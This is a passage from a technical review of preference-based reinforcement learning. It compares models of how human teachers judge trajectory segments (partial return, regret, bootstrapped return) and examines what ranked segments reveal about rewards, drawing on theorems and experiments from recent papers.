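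Recent theorems about learning in stochastic environments mostly assume that the formula is known. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons of complete trajectories, using a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. They assume Bradley–Terry noise with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how sharply the teacher discriminates. They also assume that the learner's function classes can represent the relevant rewards and values, and that a suitable spread of data can cover the situations its policies reach. Returns lie between 0 and 1 in their setting, so applying their result to the counterexample would require dividing its returns by 21 and raising $\beta$ to 21 to keep the same error rates. Their bound omits a constant that depends on $\beta$,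 and this constant would reflect the extra samples needed to observe rare mistakes.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, make the same assumption about noise. In each episode, their learner runs two policies from a common start and receives one label indicating which trajectory the teacher preferred. They show that the learned policy's value converges to the optimal policy's value for a broad class of reward and transition functions. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, allow for a rater of limited competence, whose comparisons may be biased as well as noisy. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and environment dynamics, and they bound its expected shortfall from the best policy.

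A learner may not need to know the formula in advance. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), which deals with language models, assumes only that the probability of choosing an answer never falls as its advantage grows, and fits the shape of that relationship together with the policy. This is plausible because the same relationship must hold for every pair. If the relationship is strictly increasing and the teacher prefers A to B exactly as often as B to C, then A's advantage over B equals B's advantage over C. With enough intermediate outcomes, one can measure a large advantage by adding up smaller, equal ones.

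But the relationship between error rates and strength of preference may differ from pair to pair. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, one that removes an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases. How often they choose it depends on how easy the difference is to see, which isn't the same as how much it matters. This seems to me the best reason to distrust error rates as a measure of strength, and collecting more data doesn't solve the problem.

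Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so a learner must estimate error rates by pooling pairs it treats as similar.

### Asking about gambles or amounts

A more direct approach is to ask the teacher about the gamble itself. In the counterexample, it is enough to ask once whether the teacher prefers the safe outcome or an even chance of winning and losing. A teacher with a winning reward of 11 takes the gamble, and one with 9 refuses. For other gambles, one can vary the probability of winning to find where the teacher is indifferent, halving the range of possible values with each question. Ten questions locate this probability to within a tenth of a percentage point, provided the teacher answers consistently.

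Agreement on lotteries also restores the guarantee. The optimal policy's lottery has the highest expected learned return, so if the teacher ranks lotteries in the same order, that lottery is at the top of the teacher's ranking as well. (A teacher who judged decisions by their quality instead of their luck would also reveal which action is better, as Knox and colleagues show with their regret model.)

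But people often violate the conditions of expected utility theory. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe actual choices, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and give too much weight to rare events. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a gain of $x$ has a subjective value of $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ has a subjective value of $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$. Someone with those values who treats the safe outcome as neutral would refuse the even gamble until the winning reward reached about 25, even without misjudging the probabilities. A learner that assumed expected utility would conclude from the refusals that winning was worth less than 10.

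Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested how such a mismatch affects a robot moving among pedestrians. They simulated each of the robot's seven possible actions 50 times per scene to obtain its distribution of outcomes, including rare collisions. Artificial teachers, some following expected utility and others prospect theory, then compared the actions, with logistic noise. When the teacher followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions, by the teacher's own standard, than a learner that estimated the teacher's attitude to risk along with the reward. When the teacher followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better. The experiment shows that the mismatch can matter, but the teachers followed the same formulas that the learners were fitting, so it doesn't establish which learner would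 suit real people.

Whitfill and Slocum measure strength of preference in money. Their labellers say how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and the reward model learns to predict these amounts. They prove that, with enough data, maximising the average of this reward gives the preferred model. The proof assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much to the labeller as $1. The labellers also stated amounts without having to pay them.

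Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the two options. In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on ordinary comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts did so 92% of the time and training on comparisons 33%.

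Full training of a chatbot gave smaller differences. Both methods produced the preferred answer about 51% of the time on new examples. When the researchers weighted the examples by the stated amounts, the method trained on amounts reached 57% and the other 53%. The method trained on amounts did worse on style, as one would expect if it gave priority to more important problems. The results suggest that people can report strengths of preference well enough to be useful, though the small test is much closer to the theoretical question than the chatbot results are.

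### Comparing batches of trajectories

The teacher could also look at many trajectories from each policy and judge which batch is better overall. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, build an algorithm on this idea that needs neither a reward model nor a known noise formula. It improves a policy network by repeating these steps:

1. Change all the network's parameters slightly, in a random direction $v$.
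2. Run the old and new policies to produce $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ trajectories in each batch.
3. Ask the teacher which batch in each pair is better, and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters in direction $v$ if the new policy wins the vote, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

A small step along $v$ raises the policy's expected return when $v$ points partly along the gradient of that return, so these steps improve the policy on average. The algorithm needs only a comparison of which policy is better, not by how much.

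The batches matter because a majority vote on single trajectories can favour the worse policy. In Zhang and Ying's example, the old policy always earns 1. The new policy earns 2 with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes a gamble that earns 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The gamble averages 1, so the new policy has the higher expected return, $1 + \varepsilon$. But the new policy wins a single comparison with probability $0.2 + 0.8\varepsilon$, which is below one half when $\varepsilon$ is less than 3/8. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, a teacher who makes no mistakes prefers the new policy's trajectory 40% of the time, and adding more votes makes the wrong result more likely.

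Comparing batches of trajectories also solves the problem of the safe and risky actions. With one trajectory per batch, a perfectly accurate teacher prefers the risky action half the time, whether winning is worth 11 or 9. With 100 trajectories per batch, the risky batch has the higher average about 69% of the time if winning is worth 11, and about 31% of the time if it is worth 9. A majority vote over many such pairs would identify the better action.

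Zhang and Ying assume that the teacher's probability of preferring a batch is some unknown function $\sigma$ of the difference in average return. This function must be smooth and strictly increasing, give even odds when the averages are equal, and treat the two batches symmetrically. Expected return must also vary smoothly with the network's parameters. Their theorem then says that, with suitable settings, the expected size of the gradient (the slope of expected return with respect to the parameters) is at most of order

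$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D^*}\right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ the length of an episode and $T$ the number of updates. The slope $\sigma'(0)$ measures how sensitive the teacher is to small differences. The last term, $\varepsilon_D^*$, is the difference in expected return below which batches of size $D$ may fail to show which policy is better. It shrinks at least as fast as $H/\sqrt{D}$, so halving this bound's contribution to the error takes batches 16 times as large.

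A small gradient means the policy is close to a stationary point, where slight changes to the parameters make almost no difference to expected return. That point could be a local optimum with a much lower expected return than the best policy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the teacher's preferred policy.

The method also needs cardinal information. To compare a safe batch with a risky one containing 48 wins and 52 losses, the teacher has to judge whether the wins make up for the losses. Someone who knew only that winning is better than playing safe, and playing safe is better than losing, couldn't make that judgement. The algorithm leaves the averaging to the teacher, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may do this poorly for large batches.

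Their experiments don't test that ability. In two simulated robotics tasks, programs compared one trajectory with another, and the environments were mostly deterministic. When the researchers replaced logistic noise with linear noise, the new algorithm's final return fell by about 50 in each task. The return of an earlier algorithm of theirs, which assumes logistic noise, fell by about 390 in one task and 250 in the other. The new algorithm was also robust in a grid world where random disturbances often changed the agent's moves.

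However, linear noise is a favourable case for single comparisons. If the probability of winning a comparison rises linearly with the difference in return, a policy's average win rate depends only on the difference in expected return, and $\varepsilon_D^*$ is zero even for batches of one. The harder case is a teacher whose choices are nearly certain, as in the example with the gamble worth 1. In the published version, Zhang and Ying describe the experiments as a proof of concept, not definitive validation with human teachers.

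## The view that teachers judge where a segment leads

A teacher who adds up the rewards inside a segment ignores whatever happens after it ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this, giving the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it contains no penalty, while the second contains a small one. Most viewers would probably still prefer the second, because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

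A learning program that assumes partial return can still fit this choice by giving driving at the wall a lower reward than scraping it. But for the teacher, driving at the wall is bad only because of the crash that follows. So a reward model can rank every segment as the teacher does without having learned the teacher's reward, and it is then unclear what an agent maximising the model's reward will do.

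The problem arises only when segments stop before the task ends. If two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, the teacher has nothing left to predict. In a deterministic environment, a teacher who looks ahead then ranks them in the same order as partial return, so the proof for complete trajectories still holds.

### Regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how much expected return its actions lose compared with optimal actions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$, known as the state's optimal value. If nothing is random and there is no discounting, a segment $\sigma$ that runs from $s_0$ to $s_n$ has a regret of

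$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the best total still possible after the agent has behaved as the segment shows. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape −1 and safe driving 0. The first car starts in a state worth 0, collects 0 and ends in a state worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second car starts in a state worth −1, because a scrape is the best possible outcome from there. It collects −1 and ends in a state worth 0, so its regret is 0.

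In a stochastic environment, this formula penalises bad luck. On the icy ramp with $\gamma = 0.9$, the junction is worth 7.2. If the robot goes right and slides into the ditch, the discounted version of the formula gives a regret of 7.2. Going left gives only 6.2, although right is the better choice. Knox and colleagues therefore use the average result of each action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

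$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Now going right has a regret of 0 wherever the robot ends up, and going left still has a regret of 6.2. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and how they are asked. In the regret model, the teacher's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with negative regret in place of partial return.

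A ranking by regret determines the optimal policies even when the environment is stochastic and the teacher never makes a mistake. Suppose the teacher compares all pairs of segments of some fixed length, and picks the one with less regret more often than not. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Every state has an optimal action, so segments with no regret exist, and they rank highest. An action is therefore optimal in a state exactly when some top-ranked segment includes that action in that state. So any other reward function that produces the same ranking by regret has the same optimal policies.

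This works for segments of any length, and the learner doesn't need to know the discount factor. Partial return doesn't give the same guarantee. It can fail because of chance, because tasks vary in length, or because one-step segments contain no information about discounting.

Regret avoids the objection about gambles because the teacher has already evaluated the gamble. To rank the safe and risky actions by regret, the teacher must know whether an even chance of winning 11 makes up for an even chance of losing 10, which is what the agent needed to find out. The theorem is sound, but it assumes a very well-informed teacher, since anyone who can rank all one-step segments by regret already knows the optimal action in every state.

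### How people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Participants learned these amounts as dollars and practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

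The researchers dropped people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On comparisons not used for fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing at even odds. The partial return model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model described people's choices better, but both models predicted individual choices poorly.

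The data also contain more direct evidence that people look ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that moved the van to a more valuable state, with correlations of at least 0.3.

The researchers then used each model to learn a reward function from the human choices, and computed the best policy for that reward function. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With between about 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the partial return model. Without those data, that model led to policies worse than random driving.

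These results come from one small deterministic task, and the participants had been taught its rewards. They support the claim that people look ahead, but they can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck is involved, because the two formulas for regret agree when nothing is random.

Other researchers have since built on the finding. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the change in expected return to simulate human teachers' preferences, on the grounds that labels based on partial return don't match human judgements. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to unfinished reasoning by language models. It argues that people judge an incomplete attempt by how they imagine it will continue, and that a pessimistic guess can reverse their preference.

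### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people look ahead, it is puzzling that systems which assume partial return work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The optimal advantage of an action is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is the regret of a single step with its sign reversed. A segment's negative regret is the sum of its advantages, just as its partial return is the sum of its rewards. When a program fits a sum of step scores to choices based on regret, the scores it learns are therefore advantages, even though its designers call them rewards.

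An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still behaves optimally, whatever discount factor it uses. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. The agent therefore gets the highest possible return, 0, by always taking the best action. Any other action gives a negative reward that later rewards can't offset, because none of them are positive.

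Suppose the teacher judges regret on the icy ramp with $\gamma = 0.9$. Going right has an advantage of 0 and going left has an advantage of −6.2. An agent trained on these advantages goes right even if its own discount factor is 0.5, because the advantages already include the teacher's view of later rewards. If the same agent were trained on the true reward, it would go left.

But the advantages differ from the teacher's reward. The robot has no choices in the depot or the ditch, so every step in either place has an advantage of 0, and the learned function scores the two places equally. Suppose the ice gets worse and the robot slides into the ditch 95% of the time. Under the true reward, going right is worth 0.45 and going left is worth 1, so the robot should go left. If it maximises the old advantages, it will still go right. The learned function gives the right policy in the environment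 the teacher had in mind, but it may give the wrong one in a different environment.

Even in the original environment, a learned advantage function is only an approximation. Adding a constant to every score leaves all comparisons of equal-length segments unchanged, so these comparisons can't ensure that the highest score in each state is 0. In a task without discounting, if the agent can return to an earlier state with a positive total score, it will repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish as soon as doing so gives a higher total score than continuing, even where it should continue.

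Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters by running 1,080 simulations in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent did better from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the optimal policy finishes the task. In the other two, both agents were nearly optimal. When the segments included steps after the end of a task, with a reward of 0, the highest scores were closer to 0 but not exactly 0.

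Treating advantages as rewards can speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to wait for the consequences of its actions. In 100 environments, a standard algorithm learned faster from approximate advantages than from the true reward. But when preferences reflect regret, the researchers recommend just taking the highest-scoring action, because this needs no further training and isn't affected by the constant.

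This view also extends to chatbot training. Developers typically optimise each reply on its own, as if the discount factor were 0, although a reply can affect the rest of a conversation. On this view, if raters choose replies by regret, they have already taken the later conversation into account, so picking the reply with the highest score is correct.

### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model requires the teacher to know how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example where the teacher is wrong. A robot in a grid should reach a treasure quickly. The teacher wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a segment in which it moves left. A learner that assumes the regret model and knows the real layout can explain this choice only by inferring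 a large reward on the left. The robot then pursues that reward instead of the treasure.

Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds to a segment's rewards the teacher's estimate of what will follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

Here $V$ is the future return the teacher expects from the last state, which may be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together. In the treasure example, the teacher's mistake appears as a high $V$ at the left edge, while $r$ still describes the goal. The agent can then discard $V$ and plan with $r$ and its own knowledge of the grid.

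Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works. It connects the teacher's preferences between segments with the teacher's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories, and it rests on two axioms:

- *Reward representation*: some reward function $r(s,a)$ expresses the teacher's preferences between lotteries. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when the difference between their expected discounted returns has a limit of 0 or more as $\gamma$ tends to 1.
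- *Alignment*: the teacher has in mind some policy and some set of transition probabilities, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues in the imagined way. In the imagined future, the long-run share of time in each state must not depend on where that future starts.

The theorem shows that some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces the teacher's preferences between all segments, and that in any such pair $r$ also expresses the teacher's preferences between lotteries, even if the teacher's beliefs about the future are wrong.

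The proof of the first part subtracts the average reward per step in the imagined future from every reward. By the second axiom, this average is the same after every segment. The expected sum of the reduced rewards over the imagined future is then finite in the limit and depends only on the state where the segment ends, so it can serve as $V$. Adding this $V$ to the sum of the reduced rewards within a segment gives the teacher's ranking of segments.

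The second part needs only segments that end in the same state. Their values of $V$ cancel, so only their rewards affect the ranking. Suppose two reward functions both fit the teacher's rankings, and rescale each so that the worst step scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the first function gives a third step 0.6 and the second gives it 0.4, they disagree on whether a segment that repeats this step ranks above an equally long one that alternates between the best and worst steps, which averages 0.5. They therefore can't both match the teacher. Longer segments reveal smaller differences, so the functions can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, and neither affects preferences between endless lotteries.

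The learner asks the teacher about a segment that spends half its time on the best step, instead of a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome. The answers supply the cardinal information that a ranking of a few outcomes lacks, even if the teacher makes no mistakes and never compares explicit gambles.

The assumptions are demanding, though. The proof uses arbitrary sequences of states and actions, including some that the environment might never produce. The second axiom also excludes a teacher who expects permanent consequences. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the warehouse example, where a teacher who knows that the robot will stay in the depot or the ditch for ever expects a different long-run future after each.

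In the limit as $\gamma$ tends to 1, the teacher in effect compares average reward per step first, and counts temporary gains only when the averages are equal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent with a fixed discount factor will find the policy such a teacher prefers. At the icy junction, for example, going right is optimal only when $\gamma$ is above 5/9, but a very patient teacher would always want the robot to go right.

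Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea with two simulated teachers and a grid of 25 squares. Both teachers wanted the robot to reach one corner and stay there, but one believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The teachers compared short segments with Bradley–Terry noise. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, which confirms that it can separate a goal from a mistaken belief. When no pair of segments ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Larger values of $V$ slowed learning, and comparing segments that end in the same state sped it up, because $V$ then cancels.

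Marklund and Van Roy also analyse what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited data guarantee a reward that matches the teacher's goals. Its results for teachers who judge by regret apply when the agent knows the true transition probabilities.

| How the teacher judges segments | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
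|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | no | no | yes |

The safest choice here is to assume that teachers judge by bootstrapped return, partly because partial return is the special case in which $V$ is 0 everywhere. But this assumption doesn't help when a teacher judges by regret and misunderstands the environment. The mistake then affects the teacher's score for every step, so the learner can't isolate it in an estimate of the last state's value.

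### Segments that end in a forecast

Assmus and colleagues apply a similar idea to the problem with a fixed discount factor. Their algorithm, SP3O, trains a policy directly from comparisons of segments, without a reward model. They assume that the teacher scores a segment of $L$ steps by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L, a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the teacher's estimate of the return from the last step onwards if the agent carries on with the policy that produced the segment. The estimate may be wrong by up to $\nu$ in either direction. The teacher therefore has to predict only how the agent on the screen will carry on, without knowing how an optimal agent would.

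The algorithm runs the current policy and cuts the resulting trajectories into segments. It collects several judgements of each pair of segments and uses the log odds of the answers to estimate the difference between their scores. This estimate depends on the Bradley–Terry formula, or some other known link between scores and choices. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segments more probable.

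A theorem about the policy gradient, the slope of expected return with respect to the policy's parameters, explains why comparing short segments can improve behaviour in an endless task. Assmus and colleagues define a short task of $L$ steps. Its last reward is the true expected return of everything that follows, and its start states are drawn from the segment starts along the original trajectories, with later ones given less weight. When the segments come from the current policy, the gradient in the endless task is exactly $1/(1-\gamma^L)$ times the gradient in the short one. This factor is positive, so the two gradients have the same direction. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 20$, it is about 5.5.

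The proof uses the fact that a policy gradient depends only on how much discounted time the agent spends in each state and the expected return from each action there. The choice of start states makes the discounted time the same in both tasks, and the last reward makes the expected returns the same. The theorem assumes true future returns. It guarantees only a direction of improvement, so the agent could still end up at a local optimum.

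When the teacher's forecasts are wrong, the length of the segments matters. If the teacher watches $N$ steps in total, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in estimating the policy's value in the short task is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{L\log(2/\delta)/N}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

The first term grows with $L$ because longer segments mean fewer of them, while the second shrinks because the forecast starts later and is discounted more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a million observed steps, $\delta = 0.05$ and forecasts that can be wrong by as much as 10, the bound is about 9.1 for 20-step segments, 3.8 for 300-step segments and 6.1 for 1,000-step segments. With only 100,000 observed steps, the length that minimises the bound falls from about 300 to about 135.

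Assmus and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated running robot, where the best segment length rose as the amount of viewing increased. On three simulated robots, they compared SP3O with three other methods that compare complete trajectories and don't use a reward model. At the longest horizon, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot with at least one of the segment lengths tried. But programs made the comparisons, giving 50 answers for each pair. As forecasts, they used the rewards that the agent later collected, which a human teacher would have to guess.

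The researchers also trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing sentences instead of whole continuations. SP3O did about as well as the best rival on short continuations and learned faster than it on longer ones. A program scored each sentence by its own toxicity, so the experiment supports using short segments but doesn't test whether teachers look ahead.

### What teachers believe about the agent

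Whether regret rankings are a good basis for learning depends largely on whether teachers know the optimal policy. Assmus and colleagues object that they often won't, and Marklund and Van Roy point out that people build AI systems partly to help with decisions they can't make well. Knox and colleagues accept that their assumption will be less true where the teacher lacks expertise. However, they designed the delivery game to make bad behaviour easy to spot but optimal behaviour hard to work out, and regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

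A teacher who knows the optimal policy may still do harm by assuming that the agent will follow it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But if the trained car drives imperfectly, a teacher who preferred the cliff road may have trained it to take a route where it drives off the edge.

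Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with whatever policy the teacher expects the agent to follow. They argue that teachers should ideally hold the beliefs that lead to the best policy the agent can reach from the available comparisons. If the teacher misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return, or $10\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. This bound holds when the teacher compares single steps without noise and the policy obeys every comparison. With unlimited noiseless comparisons and an agent that can represent any policy, the teacher should ideally assume that the agent will behave optimally, as in the original regret model.

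They tested this in a grid world with cliffs, where the agent sometimes acted at random and simulated teachers held different beliefs about how often. Correct beliefs usually led to higher returns. When the agent never acted at random, teachers who knew this produced an average return of 7.9, while those who expected random actions produced between 1.7 and 3.5. When the agent acted at random half the time, teachers with the correct belief produced −7.4, and those who believed it never did produced −8.5. But when it acted at random 10% of the time, teachers who believed it never did produced a higher return (3.1) than those with the correct belief (1.5).

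Dandekar and colleagues also studied real people, who compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster, riskier drive and a slower, more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Still, it suggests that a person whose goals have not changed may rank the same segments differently after learning something about the agent.

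One could also try to change how teachers choose, so that their choices fit the learner's assumptions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this. Showing people the calculated partial return or regret of each segment made their choices follow the chosen model closely, but calculating those numbers requires already knowing the reward. Training people to apply a model also worked well and doesn't have this problem. Changing only the wording of the question helped less consistently.

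This makes the dispute partly practical, since a designer could choose the model with the best guarantee and teach people to follow it. But training can't give people knowledge of the environment that they lack, and it may not transfer easily. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to apply their training in a new domain, the training failed for at least one of the models, possibly because the task was too tiring.

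## Whether ranked segments settle behaviour over an endless horizon

Suppose the training works and the environment is deterministic. Suppose also that the teacher judges every segment by its partial return alone, discounting rewards within it as the agent does. The objections about gambles and looking ahead then no longer apply. But the teacher still ranks finite segments, while the agent chooses between endless trajectories. Whether agreement on the segments is enough depends on which segments the teacher compares.

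### Segments of a single length

As the example of squared rewards showed, a reward model can rank one-step segments as the teacher does and still lead to a different best path. Suppose the teacher's rewards for three kinds of step are 3, 2 and 0, and the reward model has learned 3, 1 and 0. One path starts with a single step of the first kind, another starts with two steps of the second kind, and all later steps on both paths are of the third kind. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the teacher prefers the second path, because its discounted return is 3.8 and the first path's is 3. Under the reward model, the second path's return is only 1.9 and the first path's is still 3, so the agent takes the first path.

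Comparing two-step segments would expose this error, since the first two steps of each path form a pair of such segments. But for any fixed segment length, Knox and colleagues construct an environment in which comparisons of that length are not enough. At the start, the agent can either end the task immediately for a large penalty or take a detour that is one step longer than the segments.

For two-step segments, let the shortcut have a reward of −12, and let the detour have three steps. Each step of the detour has a reward of −3 for the teacher and −5 under the reward model. Without discounting, two steps of the detour add up to −6 or −10, both better than −12. A segment that includes only the last step of the detour, and then some idle time, does better still under both. So the two rankings of two-step segments agree completely. The whole detour, however, is worth −9 to the teacher and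 −15 under the model. The teacher wants the detour, and the agent takes the shortcut. (Discounting at 0.9 changes the totals to −8.13 and −13.55, which leads to the same mistake.)

In general, if the shortcut's penalty is $F$ and segments have $n$ steps, the teacher's and model's undiscounted rankings agree whenever both give each step of the detour a penalty below $F/n$. The best choice changes when that penalty passes $F/(n+1)$. The gap between these thresholds shrinks as segments get longer but never closes. With 25-step segments and a shortcut penalty of 650, the rankings would agree but the best choices would differ if the teacher's penalty per step were below 25 and the model's were between 25 and 26.

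In Knox and colleagues' simulations, longer segments did tend to produce nearly optimal policies in more tasks. The simulations covered 30 small generated delivery tasks and segment lengths from 1 to 20 steps, and the teacher was a program that judged segments by their partial return. The average rank correlation between segment length and success was 0.80 when the teacher made no mistakes and 0.51 when it did. One would expect this if longer segments leave fewer combinations of steps untested, but a correlation over 30 tasks can't rule out the constructed cases.

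### Segments of different lengths

Comparing segments of unequal length solves the problem of the detour, because the teacher can compare a three-step segment that covers the whole detour with the single step of the shortcut.

Such comparisons also reveal the ratios between rewards, even though each answer says only which segment is better. Take the teacher with rewards of 3, 2 and 0 again, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

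- Two middling steps (3.8) beat one top step (3). The middling reward must therefore be more than 53% of the top one.
- Three middling steps (5.42) beat a top step, two worthless steps and another top step (5.19). This raises the lower limit to 63.8%.
- Three middling steps lose narrowly to a top step, one worthless step and another top step (5.43). The middling reward must therefore be less than 66.8% of the top one.

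The true figure is 66.7%. If $\gamma$ is at least 1/2 and the steps can follow one another in any order, enough comparisons of this kind determine the ratio exactly.

With a small discount factor, ranked segments may not determine the ratio. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the discounted rewards after any step add up to at most a third of a point at that step, so the first step at which two segments differ decides which is better. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 therefore rank all finite segments in the same order as rewards of 3, 1 and 0. But for the same reason, both sets of rewards also rank all endless trajectories in the same order, so the uncertainty about the ratio does no harm in this case.

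How much the ranking reveals therefore depends on the environment. Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues sets limits that hold in all environments. It concerns a teacher who ranks, without mistakes, every finite segment that the environment allows:

1. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the ranking, and neither does changing the rewards for impossible transitions.
2. Apart from changes to impossible transitions, a change to the rewards can preserve the ranking only if it keeps the rewards of single steps in the same order and leaves every reward of zero at zero.

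The order of single steps must stay the same because the teacher ranks one-step segments too. A reward of zero must stay zero because the ranking determines whether each reward is positive or negative. Skalse and colleagues find the sign by comparing with an empty segment, whose return is 0. One could also compare a segment with a copy that runs one step longer, since the longer one is better exactly when the extra step has a positive reward.

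Both limits are tight. Suppose there is one state with two actions, which earn 1 and $1+\gamma$ and lead back to it. One step with the larger reward then ties with two steps with the smaller reward, which fixes the ratio at $1+\gamma$, so only rescaling preserves the ranking. At the other extreme, suppose the agent's only action takes it from one state to another for a positive reward, and it then stays there earning 0. Every positive reward gives the same ranking, so the comparisons don't determine the reward's size. The size doesn't affect the policy, because the agent has no choice to make.

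This way of separating harmless from harmful ambiguity is still in use. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), where a comparison has four possible outcomes, first identifies which rewards would produce the same comparisons and then examines which guarantees hold for all of them.

### The unknown constant

Teachers usually compare segments of equal length, so adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes none of the comparisons. It doesn't change the Bradley–Terry probabilities either, so $c$ can't be inferred even from how often the teacher makes mistakes.

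In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises every trajectory's discounted return by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the order of trajectories and the order of policies stay the same. The constant in Marklund and Van Roy's theorem is harmless for the same reason.

If the agent can end the task early, the constant matters, because it is added more times over a longer trajectory. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step changes the reward to +1. Suppose the goal is three steps away and $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the true reward, the return is −2.71 for going straight to the goal and −10 for wandering forever. Under the shifted reward, the returns are 2.71 and 10, so the agent will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Yet both rewards give the same result for every comparison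 of two equally long segments from before the goal.

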